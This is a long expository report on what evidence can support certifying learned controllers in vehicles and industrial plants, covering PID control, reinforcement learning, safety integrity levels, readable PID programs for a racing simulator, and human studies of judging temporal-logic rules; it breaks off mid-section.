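# Evidence for Certifying Learned Controllers in Vehicles and Industrial Plants

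## Learned controllers, safety cases and the basic terms

A controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions, such as opening a throttle or changing a pump's speed. Engineers have traditionally designed controllers by hand, using physical models of the machinery and long experience. A learned controller is one that an algorithm finds from recorded data or by trial and error. Anyone who wants to use one in a car or chemical plant has to persuade someone else, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, that it is safe. One proposal for making this easier is to have the algorithm produce controllers as short programs that engineers can read.

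### Feedback and the PID controller

Cruise control is an everyday example of feedback. The device senses the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver wants, and accelerates or slows the car accordingly, as Caltech's *Cruise control* explains. The controller and the system it controls, here the car, form a closed loop because each affects the other over time. The throttle changes the car's speed, and the next speed reading changes the throttle. Hills and headwinds act from outside the loop, but the controller needs no sensor for either because it can detect the resulting loss of speed.

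Most industrial feedback runs on the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Its input is the error e, the wanted value minus the measured one. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give the ideal form as

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(τ) dτ + Kd · de(t)/dt

where u is the command to the machinery, the integral runs from the start up to the present moment, and the three gains Kp, Ki and Kd are numbers that somebody has to choose.

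The proportional term responds to the present error. On its own it usually leaves some error in place, because on a hill it holds the throttle further open only while the car is below the set speed. In Åström and Murray's simple car model, with a proportional gain of 0.5 and a slope of 4 degrees, the car settles about 1 metre per second below a set speed of 20 metres per second.

The integral term responds to the sum of past errors, and it removes that shortfall. When the loop settles, the command and the error are both constant. If that constant error were not zero, the sum would keep changing and so would the command, which means the loop would not have settled. This holds for any controlled system that settles.

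The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Together with the proportional term, it acts on a forecast of the error, made by extending the current trend a short time ahead in a straight line. The derivative term damps oscillation but also amplifies sensor noise, and many industrial controllers leave it out.

Too high a gain can make a control loop unstable. In a test system that Åström and Murray use, proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave lasting errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, but the response swings more with each increase, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. PID control is still nearly universal. They cite a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID.

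### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At each step, the algorithm observes the state of the controlled system, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The controller is called a policy. A policy maps every state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chemical process whose state is a temperature and a concentration. One available action is a high flow of coolant. Because of disturbances, choosing it at medium temperature has a 90% chance of lowering the temperature and a 10% chance of leaving it unchanged. A cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, penalises distance from the target state and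 energy use. The algorithm looks for the policy with the lowest total cost over time.

One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update after each step as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

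Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. In each state, the finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network approximates the estimates or the policy itself.

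This procedure does not guarantee safety. A designer can penalise dangerous states, but the algorithm trades that penalty against everything else in the reward. Bloor and colleagues note that the usual way of adding constraints satisfies them only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems. They also note that standard formulations do not by themselves provide a stable closed loop.

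A learned controller can take several forms. A neural network is a formula with many numerical weights. It multiplies the sensor readings by weights, sums them, transforms the sums and repeats this layer by layer. A readable program is a few lines of conditions and arithmetic, like the programs that switch between PID controllers to drive a simulated racing car. An algorithm can learn such a program directly, or first train a neural network and then fit a program that imitates it. Of the 88 works on understandable policies that Saulières sorts by form, only 8 produce programs, while 27 produce decision trees.

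The third form is a PID controller that keeps the standard formula but learns its three gains. Bloor and colleagues describe one method that trains on many simulated processes so that it can quickly tune controllers for new ones, and another that builds the PID structure into a neural network policy. Gains that are fixed after training are as easy to inspect as gains an engineer chose by hand, but if a network keeps adjusting them during operation, a reader has to understand the network as well as the formula.

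### Following one decision and understanding the whole

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a controller gets from inputs to actions. Researchers distinguish a local explanation, which accounts for one action, from a global explanation, which describes the whole policy. A fixed PID controller allows both. A reader can calculate a single throttle command from the three gains and the error, its sum and its rate of change, and the same gains determine the response to every other input. With a program that has thirty branches, an engineer can trace which branch caused a particular instance of hard braking and check the arithmetic, but still not know whether some rare combination of speed and slope leads to an unwanted branch.

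Fully understanding a controller is not enough to understand the closed loop, which also depends on how the controlled system responds. A gain of 8 made Åström and Murray's test system unstable, but the controller's text alone does not show that a gain of 8 is worse than a gain of 5.

Engineers also argued about transparency when programmable controllers began to replace the electromechanical relays that had run industrial shutdown logic until the 1980s. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), many specialists doubted that the new controllers were fit for safety work because software was less transparent and harder to verify, and its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them. The industry responded by developing common methods for building and checking such systems, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 as the standard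 IEC 61508.

### Hazards, safety cases and certificates

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the hazards are the rotating drum and the water, and the hazardous event is somebody opening the door while the machine runs. Risk combines the severity of the possible harm with the probability that it occurs. In the standard vocabulary, safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so a claim that a machine is safe depends on somebody's decision about how much risk to accept.

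For control systems, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, write the quantity to keep within the accepted limit as a product of four factors:

- the rate of hazardous behaviour
- the probability that such behaviour leads to a critical event
- the probability that the system cannot control the event
- the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm

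A better controller reduces risk by lowering the rate of hazardous behaviour. A separate guard that intervenes near a limit can also reduce risk without changing that rate, by making critical events easier to control.

Verification checks the result of each development stage against the specification from the previous stage, for instance whether the code computes the PID formula with the gains in the design document. Validation checks whether the finished system does what its users need. A system can pass every verification step and still fail validation because its specification was wrong. Learned controllers make both harder. Hess and colleagues point out that much of a learned controller's behaviour comes from training data rather than an explicit specification, so a verifier may have little to compare it with.

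Both checks apply only within stated limits. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather for a vehicle, or certain feedstocks and temperatures for a reactor. Evidence from inside the domain is of little use for predicting what happens outside it. A developer can make a safety claim easier to support by narrowing the domain.

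A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which summarizes a draft United Nations rule, lists its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For example, a claim might be that a delivery robot will not strike a pedestrian at more than walking pace. The evidence might be a braking test, and the argument has to explain why that test supports the claim. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single numerical pass mark. Safety cases are now part of international vehicle regulation, since a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless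 vehicles* (2026).

Certification is an outside body's formal confirmation that a product meets a set of requirements. For IEC 61508, the certifier is usually an independent company, such as Exida or one of the German TÜV firms. The buyer of a certified product still has to show that it suits the installation.

### Failure rates and the length of a clean record

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions, which are specific protective actions such as shutting down a reactor when its pressure rises too high. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) defines a safety integrity level, or SIL, as "a target probability of dangerous failure of a defined safety function". Lundteigen gives the bands below for the four levels, in dangerous failures per hour, for functions that operate continuously or are needed at least once a year. The last column converts them into the average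 time between dangerous failures for one machine that never stops.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Higher levels also impose stricter requirements on design, software and working procedures, because a calculated failure rate leaves out some kinds of fault. The scheme covers an ordinary control function when safety depends on the function running continuously, as in much machinery and railway signalling.

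How long must a machine run without failure before its record supports such a number? Suppose that it goes through n trials, that each has the same unknown probability p of a dangerous failure, and that no trial affects another. The probability of getting through all of them cleanly is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure probability were any higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. In that sense, n failure-free trials bound the failure probability at about 3/n with 95% confidence. For continuous operation at a constant failure rate λ, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and the bound on λ is about 3/T.

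Showing with 95% confidence that a machine has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, requires 3 divided by 0.000001, or 3 million, failure-free hours. At about 8,766 hours a year, one machine would have to run continuously for some 340 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same 3 million hours, and 4.6 million for 99% confidence. A single failure raises the 95% figure to about 4.7 million. A hundred identical machines could collect 3 million hours in three and a half years, but they would still need more than three centuries for the SIL 4 threshold. One machine's year without a dangerous failure supports a bound of about 1 failure in 2,900 hours, which is 34 times too weak even for SIL 1.

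These figures assume ideal conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the situations the software meets in future must have exactly the same distribution as those in its record, that the probability of failure must stay constant, and that somebody must have detected every failure. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on satellite positioning at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. No number of failure-free hours with good reception would have revealed this dependence. The requirement of a constant failure probability also matters for a learned controller, because retraining produces a different controller, and the old hours do not count for it without further argument.

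Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases where anyone had adequately shown assessors that the software in a safety function met the failure rate implied by its safety integrity level (SIL). Hours in service alone are therefore unlikely to support a demanding claim. Engineers can also read the controller, prove properties of it, add an independent guard, or search for its failures in simulation. Which safety claims does each kind of evidence support?

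## Learning controllers in the form of PID programs

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) present an algorithm that learns to control a simulated racing car and writes the controller in a form an engineer can read. The algorithm combines reinforcement learning with program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a stated goal. Its output is a short program that can switch between PID controllers.

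### The policy language and the sketch

The car runs in TORCS, a racing simulator that AI researchers often use. At every step the controller receives 29 sensor readings and sets the acceleration and steering.

Verma and colleagues first defined a small programming language for controllers. A program in this language takes the history of each sensor's readings and returns an action. Besides numbers and arithmetic, the language has two main operations. The first, "peek", picks a single reading out of a history, such as the latest one or the one before it. The second, "fold", runs through a history and combines its entries, for instance by adding them up. These are enough to write a PID controller that works in discrete steps. If ε is the target value for a sensor, the three terms are

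- proportional: ε − latest reading
- integral: the sum of (ε − reading) over recent readings
- derivative: previous reading − latest reading

The derivative term has this order because, with a fixed target, the error falls when the reading rises.

In the racing experiments, the sum covers only the five latest readings, which weakens the integral term. Unlike a full integral, this sum stops changing once the last five errors are equal, so the loop can settle with an error remaining.

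The language allows far more programs than any search could try, so the designer supplies a sketch, a template that fixes the program's shape and leaves its conditions and numbers open. In the racing sketch, a program is either one PID controller or an if-then-else statement whose two branches are themselves programs of the same kind. Each condition tests whether a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings is above zero, or combines several such tests with "and" or "or". The algorithm must find how many branches to use, which sensors each part reads, and the thresholds and gains. The sketch includes a lot of engineering knowledge, above all the assumption that switching among PID controllers is a sensible way to drive.

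### Searching for a program that imitates a neural network

The obvious search would try programs in the simulator and keep whichever earns the most reward. It works badly, because the reward adds up over a long drive and a small edit to a program can change it erratically. Verma and colleagues instead train a neural network to drive by ordinary reinforcement learning, and then look for the program that imitates the network most closely. Their algorithm goes through these steps:

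1. The network drives one lap, and the algorithm records the sensor histories together with the network's actions.
2. The algorithm generates a pool of programs that roughly reproduce those actions, runs them in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest reward.
3. The current program drives a lap. For every situation on that lap, the algorithm computes what the network would have done and adds the pair to its records.
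4. The algorithm makes templates that resemble the current program. It replaces the numbers with blanks, deletes some parts and regrows them by the rules of the sketch, trying shorter templates first.
5. For each template, Bayesian optimisation, a method that looks for good values in few trials, fills in the numbers. It minimises the total distance between the program's actions and the network's over all recorded histories. The closest program becomes the current one.

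Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 is included because a program that imitates the network imperfectly gets into situations the network never encountered. For example, a program that drifts slightly wide soon reaches a part of the track where the network never drove, and records of the network's own lap don't show how to recover from there. The added histories supply the action the network would take in those positions.

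The finished controller contains no part of the network. The network's faults matter only where the program reproduces them, and an assessor can examine the program without knowing anything about the network.

### The arithmetic of one acceleration program

The algorithm found this acceleration program by training on Aalborg, the harder of two tracks. In plain notation it is

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
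  then 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
  else 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the centre line, and RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The program ignores the other 27 sensors. At first sight, it simply sets a target engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 everywhere else.

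Suppose that the car is slightly off centre, with TrackPos at 0.02, and that the last five engine speeds were 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.37 and 0.38. The second branch applies, and its three terms are

- proportional: 3.97 × (0.40 − 0.38) = 0.079
- integral: 0.01 × (0.06 + 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.002
- derivative: 48.79 × (0.37 − 0.38) = −0.488

The output is about −0.41. This command is strongly negative, even though the engine is below its target speed, because the speed has risen by one hundredth since the previous reading.

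The derivative gain is about twelve times the proportional gain, so a change of 0.01 between two readings has as much effect as a standing error of 0.12. Switching branches moves the target by 0.04 and the output by about 0.16, which a change of 0.0033 in engine speed cancels. The integral term can never contribute more than 0.03. The program therefore mostly resists changes in engine speed, although the condition about the centre line is the most prominent part of its layout. Anyone reviewing it has to work through the numbers as well as the structure. A large derivative gain also amplifies sensor noise, which is not apparent from the layout.

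### What Verma and colleagues proved

Because the controllers are short programs, Verma and colleagues could use standard software verification tools to prove properties of them. Their neural network, with three layers of 600 nodes each, was too large for the neural network verification tools of the time.

Verma and colleagues proved that if engine speed stays between 0 and 1 and track position between −1 and 1, the acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03 and the steering command within ±101.08. The derivative term again accounts for nearly all of these bounds. The steering program has a derivative gain of 49.98, and track position can change by at most 2, so the derivative term contributes up to 99.96 of the 101.08. Because the simulator already clips commands to preset ranges, Verma and colleagues concede that the bounds are of little use there and offer them as a demonstration.

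They also proved a smoothness property, that the acceleration command moves by no more than 0.49 from one step to the next if the changes in engine speed over the last six readings add up to less than 0.006. A hand calculation gives a change of at most 0.47, with 0.29 from the derivative term (48.79 × 0.006), 0.16 from a switch of branch and 0.02 from the proportional term. A similar result holds for a steering program.

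All of these statements concern only the program. They relate sensor readings to commands and include no model of the car, its tyres or the track, so they do not show that the car stays on the track, or even that the engine speed settles near its target. A program that held full throttle into every bend would satisfy both properties, since a constant command is bounded and perfectly smooth. Proving anything about the car's path requires modelling the controlled system and analysing the closed loop, which engineers can do for some PID controllers.

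### Lap times, blocked sensors and unseen tracks

The evidence about driving comes from simulated races. Verma and colleagues compared the neural network with the program from their full method and programs from reduced versions that each left out one component. The search had twelve hours to produce a program that could complete a three-lap race.

| Controller | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
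|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program, no branches allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program, no network to imitate | 2:07.09 | none found |
| Program, no added histories | none found | none found |
| Program, no sketch | none found | none found |

The program was 13% slower than the network on CG-Speedway-1, the easier track, and 45% slower on Aalborg. The method needed both the sketch and the added histories. Without the network to imitate, the search found only a very slow program for CG-Speedway-1 and none for Aalborg. Branches mattered much less. A plain PID controller without branches came within 0.04 seconds of the full program on CG-Speedway-1 and within about six seconds on Aalborg, and the published steering programs for both tracks also have no branches. In these races, then, the method mostly found good gains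 for ordinary PID controllers.

The programs steered more smoothly than the network. Over a race on Aalborg, the standard deviation of the steering command was 0.25 for the program and 0.90 for the network.

Verma and colleagues also blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors at random, choosing these two because the programs depend on them. The program tolerated the faults much better than the network, but it still crashed every time. With a blocking probability of 50%, the program covered 1,976 metres on the easier track and 1,477 metres on Aalborg before crashing, while the network covered 21 and 71 metres. At 90%, the program covered 200 and 287 metres, and the network 17 and 20.

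Both controllers were tested on tracks not used in their training. The program trained on CG-Speedway-1 completed two new tracks, and the one trained on Aalborg completed two others. The networks crashed on all four, after 1,608 to 3,232 metres. This looked like strong evidence that the program form itself helps a controller cope with new conditions.

### Neural networks that learned to drive cautiously

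Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler cause. The programs drove more slowly than the networks, and a slow car has a better chance of getting round an unfamiliar sharp bend. To test this, they changed the reward for training the networks. At each moment the reward is

β · V · cos θ − |V · sin θ| − V · |d|

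where V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the sideways distance from the centre line. The first term pays for speed along the track, and the other two charge for moving sideways and for driving off centre. The original experiments correspond to β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5, which halves the payment for speed and leaves the charges as they were.

Many of the new networks did complete the unseen tracks:

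| Training track | Training runs | Learned the training track | Of those, finished the unseen tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 30 | 13 | 76% on one, 69% on the other |
| Aalborg | 15 | 4 | 100% on both |

The success rates are about a third for the first pair of tracks and just over a quarter for the second, counting all training runs, including those that never learned to complete a lap. The programs had finished the new tracks in all three of their runs.

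A neural network can thus drive these tracks without having trained on them, and the 2018 comparison does not show that the program form made the difference. Caution in general seems to explain much of the difference. The car's speed relative to the program's matters less, because the cautious networks averaged 2:24 a lap on Aalborg, faster than the program's 2:38, and still finished both new tracks. However, the Aalborg figures come from only four networks. Rajabpour and colleagues also reused the 2018 results for the original reward, so other differences in training may have contributed. Even with a reward that favoured caution, roughly a quarter to a third of the networks that had mastered the easier training track crashed on a new one.

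Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that the programs would lose their advantage if the search found faster ones. If they are right, the programs generalised partly because the search was poor at maximising the reward, and a better search algorithm could make the controllers less safe unless the designer also changes the reward.

They also re-examined a second driving task, in which a car must leave a parking space between two other cars. Here the programs were state machines, which switch between fixed manoeuvres such as "forward, steering left" when a distance passes a threshold. The parking spaces were tighter in testing than in training. Two of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 test positions, and none of the 15 networks did. Averaged over all positions, however, the networks succeeded 18% of the time and the programs 16%, so neither form was dependable.

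### Readable controllers for industrial processes

For industrial machinery, learning by trial and error on the live process is usually too dangerous. Researchers at Siemens have therefore worked from recorded data. Hein, Limmer and Runkler, in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2020, took 10,000 recorded steps of a simulated cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright. They trained a neural network to predict the cart's behaviour and then used genetic programming to find a controller. This technique keeps a population of equations, scores each one on the predictive model, and recombines and alters the best. One of the resulting controllers is

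command = 6.98 · θ + 2 · θ′ + ρ + 0.94 · ρ′

where θ is the pole's angle, ρ the cart's position, and the dashes mark rates of change. It amounts to a proportional and a derivative term for each of the two quantities, although nobody had imposed a PID template.

On the benchmark itself, where a lower penalty is better, the evolved equations averaged 2.71. Neural network controllers from the same data averaged 2.83 and a hand-tuned PID controller scored 3.04, so using readable equations did not worsen performance here. Another method, which computed the best actions directly from the predictive model, scored 1.25 on that model but 4.20 on the benchmark because it had exploited errors in the model. Hein and colleagues then built a physical cart and recorded about 17,000 steps while a person drove it with a game pad. The first equation that the algorithm produced from those data balanced the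 pole on the cart, but they offered no proof of stability.

Hein and Labisch (2021), in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, applied the same technique to a simulated chemical reactor whose temperature has to stay constant while the reaction gives off heat. For safety and acceptance, they left the existing PID controller in charge of heating and cooling. The learned equation adjusts that controller's target temperature between 352 and 365 kelvin. They trained on 100 varied simulated production runs, and the equations reduced the control error by up to 37%. The algorithm returns a series of equations of increasing complexity, and a process expert chooses among them. Hein and Labisch argue that short equations are less able to exploit model errors than a network with hundreds of parameters, and that experts can spot implausible ones. They give no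 guarantees about the reactor's temperature and did not run the controller on a real reactor.

Engineers can also use reinforcement learning only to find good settings and then discard the network. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated process with three inputs. The controller must bring the output to a target while limiting energy use and wear. Scores closer to zero are better. A PID controller can handle only one of the inputs, and it scored −291.56 with the other two in neutral. The best neural network scored −204.92, having learned to hold those two inputs at the ends of their ranges. Gu and colleagues copied the two settings, retuned the PID controller around them and reached −203.46.

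They had trained 50 networks with each of three algorithms. With two of the algorithms, the networks either solved the task or failed badly, and one failed network drove the output to 100 when the target was 70. The hybrid avoids this danger because it does not depend on a network once the engineers have fixed the settings, and they can analyse it like any other PID loop. However, the reported tests cover only one target value, and Gu and colleagues base their claim of reliability on simulated performance and the general reputation of PID control, without a stability proof.

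### Language models that write and tune controllers

Designing a sketch takes expertise, and the sketch rules out every controller its author did not think of. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sketch with a language model that writes the controller as ordinary Python code. The prompt contains a description of the task and two of the best programs so far, and the model writes an improved version. Language models are poor at choosing exact numbers, so the software replaces every number in the program with a placeholder, and a numerical optimiser tries 100 rounds of values in simulation. The software stores good programs in a database for use in later prompts.

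They tested this on five simulated tasks, each with a maximum reward of 1,000. The optimiser raised the reward from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum, from 575 to 755 for catching a ball in a cup, and from 33.8 to 152.5 for making a model of a commercial four-legged robot walk backwards. Two other walking tasks also improved. The method splits the search much as the 2018 method did, with one part proposing the structure and another filling in the numbers.

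Bosio and colleagues print all five programs, each under 35 lines. The one for the pendulum makes good engineering sense. When the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the program pushes in the direction of the swing to build up energy. Closer to upright, it applies a proportional and a derivative term. Other programs have oddities. The ball-in-cup program moves the cup sideways only if the distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071, which is always true because a distance cannot be negative. The comment above that line describes it as a refinement of horizontal movement. The program for one four-legged robot adds random noise to all twelve of its commands at every step. The noise follows a normal distribution, so the commands have no strict bound before any clipping, and a proof like the one for the racing car would fail. Short code makes such features visible,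 though reviewers might still miss them. Bosio and colleagues call their method a step towards verifiable controllers, but they prove no properties of these programs.

A more conservative use of language models keeps the PID formula and has the model choose the three gains. Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, tested this on 200 simulated processes in which a command takes effect only after a delay. Each case starts with a badly tuned controller. The model receives measurements of the response, a verbal diagnosis such as insufficient damping, and examples of good tuning. It proposes new gains, and a simulation tests them. To pass, the response must settle, overshoot its target by less than 15% and end within 1% of it. After a failure, the model receives the new measurements and tries again, up to eight times.

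DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, two large commercial models, eventually succeeded in 75% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of process. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, succeeded in only 13% and 18% of cases on the two types of process, and in most of its successes it had copied the gains exactly from the examples in its prompt. After special training, it succeeded on its first attempt in 94% of cases.

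That training included a stability check that good performance could not outweigh. A set of gains earned the lowest possible reward if it failed the Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard algebraic test for the stability of a linear closed loop, or if the loop had no margin against additional delay. Of these methods, this check comes closest to a closed-loop guarantee, but it applies only to one set of gains and one simulated process whose equations are fully known, and a real process will differ from its model. The language model itself comes with no guarantee, and Shou and colleagues write that the improvement from better prompts "should not be interpreted as a safety guarantee". In their tests, examples of aggressive tuning led one model to propose gains that produced an overshoot of 46%. In the four cases they report in detail, an established tuning formula gave a smaller accumulated error than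 any of the language models. But the formula needs a model of the process, and part of the appeal of the language model is that it can work from the observed response.

### What a fixed form costs in performance

The narrowest fixed form is a single PID controller with three learned gains. Bloor and colleagues say that building this structure into a policy network improves performance, robustness and data efficiency, but they do not claim that it provides a stability proof. In *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026) examine the mathematics of such a network and measure how much performance is lost by restricting it to PID.

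They start from the fact that a PID controller working in discrete steps is exactly a small recurrent network, which is a network with a memory. The memory holds the running sum of errors and the last error, and three adjustable weights correspond one-to-one to the three gains. They train this network on the cost of a single step, which penalises both a bad next state and a large command u. If the command affects the next state in direct proportion, the average cost is

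L = L₀ + M · E[(u − u*)²]

Here u* is the best possible command in each state, E denotes the average over states, M is a positive constant and L₀ is a cost that no controller can avoid. A PID command is a sum of three signals weighted by the gains, so the cost is a bowl-shaped function of the gains. If the training states vary enough for the three signals to be distinguishable, this function has one lowest point, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting gains.

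This proves that the learning succeeds, but only for one step at a time and for states drawn from a distribution fixed in advance. In a running loop, each command changes the states that follow. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues state that gains which are best for one step need not stabilise the system in the long run. Although the result includes the word "optimal", it could not support a certificate.

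The same equation gives the performance lost by restricting the controller to PID form. This loss is the second term, the cost that remains when even the best PID controller misses u*. In a nonlinear example it was 5.88% of the PID controller's cost. For longer runs, they measured the loss by adding a learned network, which initially contributed nothing, to a very thoroughly tuned PID controller and training the two together. On new simulated systems from three families, the cost fell by 3.5%, 3.5% and 1.9%. They had also set a target of at least a 5% improvement over the tuned PID controller when training began from ordinary gains. They missed it in all three families, and in two the result was worse than the tuned PID controller. On these systems, a well-tuned plain PID controller loses at most a few per cent of performance against this alternative, but the tuning took 650 to 1,300 times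 the computation of one training run.

The racing programs lost much more performance, with laps 13% and 45% longer than the network's. Part of that may come from the search, which favours short programs and can only imitate the network. But the acceleration program also uses only engine speed and track position. It has no information about the road ahead, so it cannot slow down before a bend and has to keep to a speed that suits the bends all the way round. A sketch or a search that used more sensors might recover some of the lost time, but the program would be longer to read and any proof would have to cover more inputs.

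## What people can tell from reading a controller

A readable controller may perform less well, but engineers can check its text. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well people can judge from the text if a machine will behave safely. Few researchers have tested this with people, and the most direct experiments use rules for a simulated robot instead of PID programs.

### Judging rules for a simulated robot

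Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to judge rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every moment, or at some moment, within a time window. The rules were for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a set of rules, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can obey the rules" or "invalid because some permitted plan loses".

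If the rules require the robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and keep away from every opponent, but don't cover the journey home, the robot can obey every rule and still lose. The rules are therefore invalid.

On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

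Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the raw formula, an English version and a decision tree, although they preferred the English. Unfamiliar symbols therefore do not explain the result. People who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, scored somewhat higher. But the 13 who rated themselves familiar with these methods were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a project manager could not have used their confidence to decide which of their judgements to trust.

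Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about controllers. Most participants were new to the notation, and all were new to the task. The rules also permitted many plans, whereas a PID program computes a single command in each situation. However, an engineer reviewing a PID program has to consider every starting state and disturbance, so, as in the experiment, finding one run that goes well doesn't show that every run will.

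Training helps people read notation more than it helps them work out its consequences. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%.

### Asking readers to work through examples

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them search for losing ones might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, with 55 people and a similar game. Two groups had to draw three winning robot paths that obeyed the rules before calling the rules valid, or one losing path that obeyed them before calling them invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that each path obeyed the rules. A control group answered without having to draw paths.

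The control group scored 62%, the group without checking 66% and the group with checking 67%, and the differences were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The overall average was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier experiment, but there were now only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. These averages leave out eight people who gave up. The bias towards "valid" did not clearly reappear.

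In the group without checking, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rules, so many people had misread the rules. But understanding the rules was not enough to judge whether they were valid. When the rules were invalid, people who answered wrongly tended to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. Three winning paths that obey the rules can make the rules look safe, but they don't rule out another path that obeys the rules and loses.

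More usefully, one participant imagined a robot trying to get caught and asked whether the rules would prevent it. Safety assessors need to read controllers this way, and Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases or having software generate them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes software of this kind, which displays example behaviours that fit a formula. The researchers used it to formally define dangerous traffic situations and found that it helped even people with a background in logic.

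Explanations can also increase trust without improving judgement. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when they reported better understanding and more trust.

### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a controller's size as a proxy for how readable it is. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for a fair way to compare different kinds of controller. They trained about 40,000 small controllers to imitate large neural networks on simulated control tasks and games. These were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and compact neural networks.

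They then rewrote each controller as plain Python with every operation spelled out. They measured the running time for one decision as a proxy for the effort of working out a single action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

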